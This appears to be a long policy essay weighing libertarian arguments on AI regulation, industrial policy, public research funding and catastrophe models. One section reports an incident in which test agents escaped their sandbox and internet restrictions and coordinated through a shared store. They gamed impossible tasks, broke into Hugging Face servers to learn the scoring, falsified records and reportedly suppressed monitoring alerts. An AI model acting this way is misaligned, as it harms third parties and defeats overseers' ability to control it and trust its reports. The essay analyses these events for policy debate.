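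None of these delays came from the EU's AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and the EU has postponed other parts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving most rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The postponement shows officials took the cost of compliance seriously, but it doesn't measure that cost. Until a rule takes effect, it can influence companies only through what they expect.

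The closest thing to an experiment is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Italy's privacy regulator objected to how OpenAI collected data and checked users' ages, published its conditions for lifting the ban, and let the service return once OpenAI had made changes. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. They first reported that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get round internet blocks. Their later study, of more than 36,000 programmers, found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

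Both results provide little evidence about the effects of a ban in 2026, when programmers give AI agents whole projects. The studies also measure the work of people who lost a tool, without testing whether the ban led developers to build fewer tools.

American state laws are even harder to assess. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026 and mainly affects the largest developers. Because they sell the same models in every state, economists have no unaffected group for comparison, a problem that Janßen and colleagues also had with apps. Colorado postponed its broader AI law in 2025, before it took effect. David Sacks says that state laws are hurting start-ups, and the laws' sponsors say that the burden is light, but hardly anyone has yet tested either prediction.

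## Have governments done better as funders and owners of technology?

The American internet, which libertarians credit to light regulation, grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for. Libertarians claim that state intervention makes technology worse, whether the state regulates, funds or owns it. Terence Kealey, a biochemist who has worked with the Cato Institute, argues that even government spending on science mostly displaces research that companies would have paid for.

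### Three costly failures

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to lead the world in AI. It bet on computers with many processors working at once, specially designed to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. The researchers built such machines, but by 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that hardly anyone wanted them. The ministry, which had spent about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million, gave the software away. Its officials were right that AI and parallel computing would matter, since today's models train on thousands of chips at once, but they chose the wrong way to build AI.

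In 1980 the United States Congress bet that oil would stay expensive and created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. The target was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, with plans to spend up to $88 billion. Oil prices then fell, and the plants could not compete. Congress closed the corporation in 1986, after it had committed roughly $1 billion to a handful of projects that produced a tiny fraction of the target. The Energy Department had separately guaranteed loans for a coal-to-gas plant in North Dakota, whose owners defaulted on about $1.5 billion.

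Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop a supersonic airliner, Concorde, for £150 million to £170 million. By the time it entered service in 1976, they had spent more than £1 billion, though inflation explains part of the increase. Only 14 went into regular service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. In 1964 a new British government wanted to withdraw, but the treaty had no exit clause and ministers feared that France would take them to court.

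Private investors also lose large sums on technology. Motorola and its partners spent about $5 billion on Iridium, a satellite telephone network that opened in November 1998. Few customers signed up, so investors stopped funding it, and it was bankrupt by the following August. Taxpayers can't withdraw their money from a failing government project in the same way.

### Why politicians keep paying

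The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six American programmes in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991): a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. They judged only the satellites a clear success, though the solar programme made real progress before the Reagan administration cut it.

In their account, a programme is easiest to stop at the start, when it is mostly laboratory work and few voters depend on it, but that is also when its backers are most hopeful. By the time engineers learn that it will cost too much, construction has begun and contractors are employing people in many congressional districts, so political support grows as the economic case weakens. Politicians who face an election soon also prefer a visible demonstration plant to several more years of research, so they build too early.

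The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee followed this pattern. Its estimated cost rose from about $700 million to several billion, and President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977. Congress kept funding it until 1983 and spent about $1.7 billion on a reactor that was never finished. Yet politicians can evidently stop a failing project, though often late. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner in 1971, while Britain and France continued with Concorde, and it closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation after six years.

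Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) argue in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* that a government's ability to let losers go matters more than its ability to pick winners, because any investor who takes risks will back some failures. They criticise the Energy Department for supporting Solyndra, a maker of solar cells, long after it was clearly going to fail. The department had guaranteed a loan of $535 million, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. But the department also lent $465 million to Tesla, which might otherwise have failed.

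### The ARPANET and Operation Warp Speed

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency started the ARPANET so that researchers could share scarce computers over long distances. It paid BBN, a small engineering firm, about $1 million for the first switching machines. Two computers in California exchanged the network's first message in October 1969. AT&T later declined to take over the network. The agency also paid to develop the technical rules that let separate networks exchange data, and the internet still uses them.

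A libertarian can answer that companies might have built an internet anyway, and that the online economy took off only after the government allowed commercial traffic in the early 1990s. Companies were building networks by the mid-1970s, but these mostly connected one manufacturer's machines. A private internet might have been less open or arrived later, though nobody can say how much later. The ARPANET is therefore stronger evidence that public money can produce something valuable than that the internet required it.

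Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for Covid-19 vaccines, had a much clearer goal. Officials reduced the risk of failure by backing vaccines that worked in different ways, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors. They signed contracts with six companies. The first two vaccines won emergency authorisation in December 2020, and by September 2021 the government had acquired 673 million doses, enough for 373 million people, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). Merck dropped another federally supported vaccine in January 2021 because it did not work well enough. A year later, only three of the six companies had a vaccine on the American market, but these were enough to supply the country.

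The contracts also differed from Concorde's open-ended funding. The government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, as *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains, so Pfizer bore the risk of failure. The programme's vaccine orders came to $29.2 billion. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports an estimate that vaccination prevented about 139,000 American deaths by early May 2021, a benefit worth between $625 billion and $1.4 trillion. Even on the lower figure, the orders would have paid for themselves if the programme deserved a small share of the credit:

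$29.2 billion ÷ $625 billion = about 5%

The true share is unknown. Companies already had strong reasons to make a vaccine, and Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, also received money from its own government. But 5% is a low threshold for a programme that paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

### What does public research return?

To look beyond famous cases, economists have compared people or places that received public money with similar ones that did not. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency behind much of America's wartime work on radar and penicillin. It signed more than 2,000 contracts and spent about half a billion dollars at wartime prices. Officials chose projects to win the war, with little thought for regional growth afterwards, so the spending was something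 like an experiment. Local clusters of technology that received a lot of this money went on to have more high-tech companies and jobs than those that received little, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

But Juhász and colleagues point out that the whole long-run effect came from the 5% of clusters that had been most innovative in 1930. NASA's spending on the moon landings, which reached 0.7% of national output, also raised manufacturing nearby, but it too went largely to places that already had expertise in the technology. A government that hopes to create a new centre of AI research in a poor region should expect a smaller effect, although a Soviet programme that built some research towns from nothing did have lasting effects. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat themselves warn against applying wartime lessons too widely.

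Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, found a cleaner test in the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees and takes no shares. Energy Department officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which should differ little except in whether they received the grant. The data cover more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013, with an average of 11 applicants and fewer than two winners per competition. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), measured the grants' effect on venture capital.

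| | Early grant, up to $150,000 | Later grant, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | Up about 250% | Doubled, but the effect is unclear when previous winners are included |
| Employees | Up 19% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | Up 15% | No significant effect |
| Chance of attracting venture capital | 19% instead of 10% | No measurable effect |

The larger grants may have done even less than Howell's results suggest. She had too few applicants to compare companies near the cutoff, and a simple comparison of winners with losers tends to overstate a grant's effect. Almost 40% of the companies that won an early grant never applied for the later one, and many of these had already found private investors. Some of the rest applied to the programme repeatedly. Seven companies applied more than 50 times each, and each previous award reduced a new grant's effect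 on patents by about 20%. The libertarian picture of firms living on subsidies fits these repeat applicants, but not the young firms that gained most.

A test at the US Air Force fits Hayek's argument about what officials can't know. In some competitions, officials specified exactly what they wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In others, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to sell its technology to the military, raise venture capital and obtain patents, while winning a tightly specified one had no measurable effect, according to Howell's NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

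Leaving the choice of companies to private investors did not work better. Most American states have offered tax credits to wealthy individuals who invest in start-ups, so that investors rather than officials choose the companies. The credits raised the number of such investments by about 18% but led to no detectable increase in new high-tech companies or jobs. Much of the money went to deals that would have happened anyway, often between entrepreneurs and their relatives.

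Santoleri and colleagues used a method like Howell's on European grants and found returns comparable to the American programme's. Companies that received an official mark of quality but no money did no better, so the money mattered. The grants also led people to start more companies in the same regions and industries. Howell's comparison of winners with losers can miss such effects on other firms, which might learn from the winners' inventions or lose investors to the winners.

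### The whole economy

Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to measure those wider effects in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). Congress may raise research budgets when the economy is already changing, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore reviewed every major postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies and looked for those that were unexpected and had no obvious connection to other causes of growth. They then tracked productivity for 15 years after each one, using data from 1948 to 2021.

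More money for civilian research raised productivity in private business, but the gain became clear only after about eight years. Civilian research capital, meaning the accumulated value of past research, averaged 3.9% of national output. A 1% increase in it eventually raised business output by about 0.06%, so the yearly return on an extra dollar was roughly:

0.06% ÷ (1% × 3.9%) = about $1.50

In their own more careful calculations, they estimate a return of 140% to 210% and attribute at least a fifth of American business productivity growth since the Second World War to government research. Companies also spent slightly more on research after the government increased funding for civilian research, which is evidence against Kealey's claim that public money displaces private money.

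Returns this high are reason for some doubt. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* finds them broadly in line with earlier estimates for private research, but most of the extra civilian money went to NASA, so the result may owe a lot to the space race. For military research, about half of the government's total, the estimates vary too much to support any conclusion. That uncertainty matters for AI because the Pentagon is a major customer. A libertarian could still object to taxing people to pay for science, but not on the grounds that the results were poor.

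### Why early studies of industrial policy misled

Industrial policy means favouring some industries over others to change what an economy produces. Economists long distrusted it, partly because studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that subsidised or protected industries had lower productivity, even in Japan and South Korea. Juhász and colleagues show why those studies could not settle whether industrial policy works.

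Take an invented example in which two industries could each grow by 10% a year. A small market failure costs one of them a percentage point, so it grows by 9% without help. The other loses five points because companies can't profit from inventions that their rivals copy. A subsidy recovers half of that loss:

10% − 5% + 2.5% = 7.5%

A researcher who compares the two industries finds that the subsidised one grows more slowly, even though the subsidy helped it. The same pattern would appear if officials gave money to their friends in badly run industries. The early studies therefore gave researchers no way to tell a good policy from a corrupt one.

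Newer studies use accidents of history to estimate the effects of protecting or promoting an industry. Napoleon's blockade of British trade protected some parts of France from competition more than others, and the better-protected regions adopted mechanical cotton spinning faster and kept their lead after the blockade ended. In the 1970s South Korea's military rulers promoted steel, ships and chemicals because they wanted to make their own weapons. The favoured industries raised their output and productivity, as did many of their customers, though a later study suggests that the policy also misallocated resources.

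Other interventions have had weaker results. Protection helped North American shipbuilders move from wood to metal in the nineteenth century, but there is little sign that it made them competitive abroad. British subsidies for poor regions created jobs without raising productivity. Across many developing countries, support for steel hurt the exports of industries that buy steel. In China, subsidies that drew new companies into shipbuilding were wasteful, while subsidies for production worked relatively well.

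The reviewers have a stake in the evidence, since Juhász wrote the French study and Lane the Korean one. But they acknowledge that most of the new studies show that a policy changed what an industry did, not that the change was worth its cost. A study that relies on a historical accident also provides little evidence of how well officials choose when lobbyists are involved. The evidence no longer supports the old view that industrial policy nearly always fails, but it doesn't support copying South Korea either.

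### Should the government own part of the AI companies?

Public funding can expose taxpayers to a company's losses without giving them a share of its gains. The government lost about half a billion dollars on Solyndra, while Tesla repaid its loan early and the public got no share of its later rise in value. Advocates of public stakes want taxpayers to share in such gains.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had suggested donating shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", a proposal Anthropic did not join. Altman later suggested a figure of 5% for all the leading companies, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Sanders's bill would impose a one-time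 50% tax that the largest companies would pay in stock.

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, count more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration has taken stakes since 2025. They cite the law professor Ilya Somin, who argues that Sanders's plan would break the Constitution's rule against taking property without just compensation. Trump's approach relies on agreement, but Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that a company can bargain freely with a government that also controls its contracts and permits. The timing of OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake supports their doubt, since the figure became public on 2 July, while the company was still waiting for official consent to release GPT-5.6 widely. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure.

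Libertarians' main objection is that a government has conflicting aims when it owns part of a company it regulates. If a safety rule would cut the company's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. Officials might therefore hesitate to enforce the rule. They might also buy the company's products when a rival's were better.

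The government already has some interest in profits, because it takes 21% of them in corporate income tax. But the tax applies to every company, so officials gain little by helping one at another's expense. If the government owned shares in only a few companies, officials would have a reason to favour them. Altman's plan would reduce favouritism among the leading developers by including all of them, but start-ups would then have to compete with companies that the government partly owned. Economists who study regulatory capture would see that advantage over start-ups as a reason for OpenAI to support the plan.

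Huddleston and DeHaven note that after the Treasury rescued General Motors (GM) in 2009, the company faced political lobbying over which dealerships and factories to close. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. Federal safety officials also twice decided not to investigate airbags that did not open in some GM cars, a fault later linked to 124 deaths. They made the first decision in 2007, before the government owned any of the company, and the second in 2010, when it was the largest shareholder. The government's conflict of interest as both owner and regulator may have influenced the second decision, but it can't explain the first.

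A small stake without votes, held by a fund independent of the agencies that test AI models, would avoid much of the conflict. But the public would then receive money without gaining control, and Sanders wants the government to have votes and board seats so that it can block decisions it considers harmful.

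## Does the record apply to a technology that might cause a catastrophe?

Vioxx killed people before its maker withdrew it, and the 737 MAX crashed twice before regulators grounded it, but both times people stopped the harm and learned from it. Permissionless innovation depends on such correction. Advocates of AI control reply that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct it. No official could recall a model that had copied itself onto thousands of strangers' computers, and an epidemic started with a model's help would keep spreading after the model was shut down.

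If they are right, the record of medicines, reactors and airliners is a poor guide, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived. AI also allows less time to learn. *Radical Optionality* points out that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from invention to wide use, while AI's abilities grow noticeably within months. *The AI Future* (Frazier 2026) recommends "iterative governance" as a middle course between doom and hype, but this approach also assumes that there will be a second attempt.

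People also call much milder harms "irreversible". Joel Thayer, writing in the Washington Examiner, says that late regulation of social media led to "near irreversible harms", by which he means entrenched companies and damage to consumers. A later Congress could still try to undo harms like these, though it would be hard.

### When waiting is worth it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to work out how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If disaster strikes, some industries that have switched can't go back.

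In their main illustration, they assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. They also assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half the industries using the new technology would be stuck with it, suffering yearly harm worth between one and five times what they used to produce.

Each year without a disaster is mildly good news. If a disaster is coming, there is a 37% chance that it won't have arrived within 20 years. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still on its way has therefore fallen from 20% to:

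(20% × 37%) ÷ (20% × 37% + 80%) = about 8%

An industry should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. The least dangerous industries go first, and in the illustration the last one switches after about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, by 3.8% a year, the last one should wait almost 60 years. The wait is longer because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters little by comparison. When the possible harm is smaller than an industry's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

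In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. The government could tax each industry according to the harm that its companies would not bear. A single tax rate for all industries would work less well because the most harmful uses may also be the most profitable. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a fixed date would also be better than no regulation. Some critics of broad AI rules might accept this because it limits only particular uses. Stout (2026), for example, says in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the hard question is where the risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point.

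The 40-year figure is only an illustration, and it assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so people lose almost nothing by waiting at first. Even the safest industry would wait about 18 years under the model's equations. The assumption about the starting point hardly fits AI, because programmers already hand whole projects to AI agents and would lose a lot from the first day of a delay.

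A better libertarian objection is that the model rules out trial and error by assuming that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use a technology safely, and that this could justify experiments in a few industries. Gans uses a different model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* and finds that liability after the event often works better than restrictions beforehand, though this depends on how large the harm could be. But liability can't compensate anyone if a catastrophe kills everyone.

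### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers extinction directly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption, at an expected cost of:

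1% × 6 = 6%

If the yearly risk is 1%, the gain is larger than the loss, so society should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, yet the decision depends on the difference.

Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should eventually stop running the AI, because rich people gain less from more money and have more to lose by dying. How soon it should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds as much satisfaction as the last, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached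 4%.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society accepts a risk of extinction once and enjoys the benefits if it survives. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| What AI delivers | Each doubling of income adds about as much as the last | Half as much | A quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
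| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the two right-hand columns, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does, because money can only improve a life so much. Longer lives justify far more risk, so the best argument for accepting the danger is medical. It resembles the libertarian case against slow drug approval, because during a delay people would die of diseases that AI might have cured.

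Jones leaves out two considerations that would probably make him more cautious. Safety research might reduce the risk while society waits. Many people also think that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas he treats them as equal.

Both models describe what a wise and honest planner would do, so a libertarian could accept them and still oppose giving the decision to the Secretary of Commerce.

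### A break-even calculation

A simple test can include that worry. Control is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss > cost of delay + expected cost of abuse

The expected cost of abuse is the chance that officials misuse the power, multiplied by the damage they would do. For example, a 5% chance of $2 trillion in damage comes to $100 billion. Here are two sets of invented inputs for the ten-year effects of a law that requires testing before release.

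| | Worried voter | Sceptical voter |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 1 percentage point | 0.01 percentage points |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $100 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Expected benefit | $1 trillion | $8 billion |
| Cost of delay | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Expected cost of abuse | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Verdict | Worthwhile by $700 billion | Not worthwhile, by $592 billion |

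The sceptic and the worried voter disagree about the law because of their figures in the top row. If they exchanged those figures and kept everything else, each would change sides. The sceptic also expects twice as much harm from delay and abuse, but exchanging those estimates would change neither verdict. The worried voter would still support the law, by $1 trillion to $600 billion, and the sceptic would still oppose it.

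The worried voter needs the law to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points, and the sceptic needs 0.75. Those thresholds are fairly close, but the voter's and the sceptic's estimates of the reduction differ by a factor of 100.

That reduction also combines two separate judgments, how likely a catastrophe is and how much of the danger the law would remove. Two people could both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still disagree widely about the reduction, because one thinks the law would remove a tenth of the danger and the other a thousandth. The June order against Anthropic probably removed very little of the danger, so even someone terrified of AI could have opposed it.

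Nozick never said how much risk justifies force. This calculation gives a figure, but libertarians who think rights have no price will reject the method. The calculation also puts a dollar value on human lives, and people who count future generations would use a far larger loss than $100 trillion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody can measure the top row directly, but events in 2026 gave some evidence of how well developers control their own systems. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models, including a research model it did not intend to release, could break into software. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions and turned a shared software store into a message board.

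Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

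METR concludes that the intruding agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, although Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers. The agents could already generate the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an extra check on how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so attacking another company did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

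The damage was small. The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). How long OpenAI took to notice is more worrying:

- **12 May:** An agent left the first known message in the software store.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and the internet, but the leaders who handled the July problems did not grasp how serious this was.
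- **8 July:** OpenAI finished rebuilding the store after an outage. Agents set up a new board the same day.
- **11 July:** Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.
- **19 July:** An OpenAI security alert led staff to investigate. They connected the agents to the attack the next day.

Hugging Face had therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

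OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but was not running it during these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this test. The failure therefore looks more like carelessness than proof that nobody can control such agents. Requiring developers to run their monitors during every test would probably be cheap, and a leading company had not taken that step on its own.

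Monitors may also become less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

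METR's report is the best outside evidence, but its independence had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove nonpublic information. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and did not check OpenAI's own report. They say they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

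A libertarian can reasonably describe the episode as trial and error working. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some training, tightened its controls and published an account, without an order from a regulator. But it learned this with little harm because the agents were trying to pass a test. If they had been pursuing something more destructive, an eight-day delay in noticing could have been disastrous. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers.

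### California goes to court

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging it had endangered the public and misled people about its safety. According to the complaint, as described by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI says it has been open about what happened, and that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

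No court has ruled on these claims. If the numbers are right, the public had heard about only a third of the incidents. That is a good argument for requiring developers to report incidents, which is the lightest of the proposed controls. It is a weaker argument for letting the government shut down products, because the attack came from a model that OpenAI was not selling.

Bonta is relying on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the state needed no AI statute to sue. The fines could be tiny. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, and if the court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be:

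80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and for orders to change its conduct, which would matter much more. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a court can't undo a catastrophe.

### Could a small chance of disaster justify anything?

Critics of AI control worry that a large enough imagined disaster will justify any power. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns against "Pascal's mugging", a philosophical puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but if the reward is big enough, even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify handing over the wallet. As a real example, *Reason* quotes advocates who would have an international coalition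 destroy rogue data centers, by air strikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war.

The puzzle depends on a minuscule probability, though, and most people who want control over AI think the probability is substantial. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, believes extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put the risk at about 10%. These are opinions that nobody can check against past extinctions. But 10% is far higher than the chance that the stranger will keep the promise, and a critic who thinks the true figure is negligible needs to give a reason.

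Broughel's warning is more useful against particular powers. A large danger doesn't justify every measure that someone proposes in its name, because each additional power has to pay for itself. Suppose that compulsory monitoring costs $10 billion and reduces the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Adding a ban on new models would cost another $2 trillion and reduce it by a further 0.2 points. On the worried voter's estimate of the loss, the ban would bring an extra benefit of:

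0.2% × $100 trillion = $200 billion

The worried voter should therefore support monitoring and oppose the ban. Anyone who proposes an air strike must likewise count the chance of starting a nuclear war against it. This method fails only if someone treats the loss from a catastrophe as infinite, because it would then justify any government power with the slightest chance of helping.

### What if the government causes the catastrophe?

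A column on the South African site Daily Friend argues that the greatest danger from AI is what governments will do to protect people from it. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* adds that fear of AI could lead to systems of control that are harder to undo than any technology. Both fears are plausible. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a government with enough of both might never have to give up power.

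The calculation can include this danger too. Suppose that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as the worried voter's catastrophe. The law would then stop being worthwhile if it raised the chance of such a tyranny by more than 0.7 percentage points, because:

0.7% × $100 trillion = $700 billion

That would use up the law's whole advantage. Supporters of control seldom do this part of the calculation, and they should.

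How much a law raises that chance depends on the kind of power it grants. The power to order a company to stop running a model does not include the power to use that model. State ownership with board seats, or a right to nationalise dangerous models, would bring officials much closer to using the technology themselves. Refusing to regulate companies wouldn't remove the danger, since the Pentagon can still buy or build AI. Preventing abuse by the state mainly requires limits on what the state may do with AI, and these can exist alongside a shutdown law for companies.

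Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning about irreversible steps also applies to political power. If Congress can't tell whether officials will abuse a new authority, it should start with one it can easily take back, such as an order that expires after 30 days, and extend it only if officials use it well.

### China and downloadable models

Many critics say that control at home would give China the lead, and that the world would then face the same dangers from AI with an authoritarian government in charge of the best models. The June order made this worry more concrete. Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that foreign customers must now choose between American models that Washington can take away and slightly less advanced alternatives, many of them open models from China.

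How much of its lead America would lose depends on the kind of control. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and that each new model must wait one month for review. If the companies keep working during the review, every release comes a month later, but the delays don't add up, so the lead shrinks once, from six months to five. A company that needs revenue or feedback from one model to build the next would lose somewhat more than a month. A year-long pause in training would put China six months ahead if it kept going. The China argument is strong against a long pause by America alone and fairly weak against a short review.

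The kind of catastrophe also matters. Being ahead helps a country defend itself against a deliberate attack, but it doesn't help much against an accident. A model that escaped from a laboratory in California could do as much harm as one that escaped in Beijing, and a developer who is racing has less time for tests. An escaped model would threaten China too, so the Chinese government has its own reasons to want limits. Froman mentions a proposal for an international treaty banning superintelligence, which he calls "rather draconian". A treaty would answer the China argument if each side could check that the other was complying, but checking would be difficult.

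Models that people can download are a harder problem, because no government can switch off every copy. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If half of the danger came from models the US government couldn't control, the worried voter's expected benefit from the law would fall from $1 trillion to $500 billion, which is still more than the $300 billion cost. If nine-tenths of the danger came from such models, the benefit would fall to $100 billion, less than the cost.

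Control over the leading companies may therefore delay the spread of similar abilities by only a few months. The delay is useful if people spend it repairing the software that attackers would target, as Mozilla's engineers did with an earlier Mythos model. A government can postpone a model's public release while letting these defenders use it, but the June order at first took Mythos 5 away from them too.

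## What would libertarians put in place of government control?

Most libertarians would have a court make an AI developer pay for harm it has caused, and some would let private inspectors check its work beforehand. Since the June order against Anthropic, several have also asked Congress for a law that limits what officials may do in an emergency.

### Making developers pay

Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts enforce it after the event, but it also affects what companies do beforehand. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a filter that removes a 5% chance of a $400 million accident. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the filter saves it an expected $20 million, so it will buy the filter even if no official knows the filter exists. Hayek's worry about what officials can't know applies less here, because the decision is made by the company,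 which knows its own model best.

The threat works only if the company can pay. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment proof". The Harvard economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a defendant takes too little care and buys too little insurance. Take a developer worth $100 billion. Stricter testing would cost it $2 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected savings are:

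- **For everyone together:** 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion
- **For the company:** 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

The testing is well worth its cost, but the company would lose $1.5 billion by paying for it. Doubling the damages would not help, because the company can't lose more than it owns. A rival worth $10 billion would save only $50 million, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the smaller developers that most of the proposed laws exempt.

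The law professor Gabriel Weil tries to fix this defect in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, so that a developer owes damages even if it was careful. He also wants them to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

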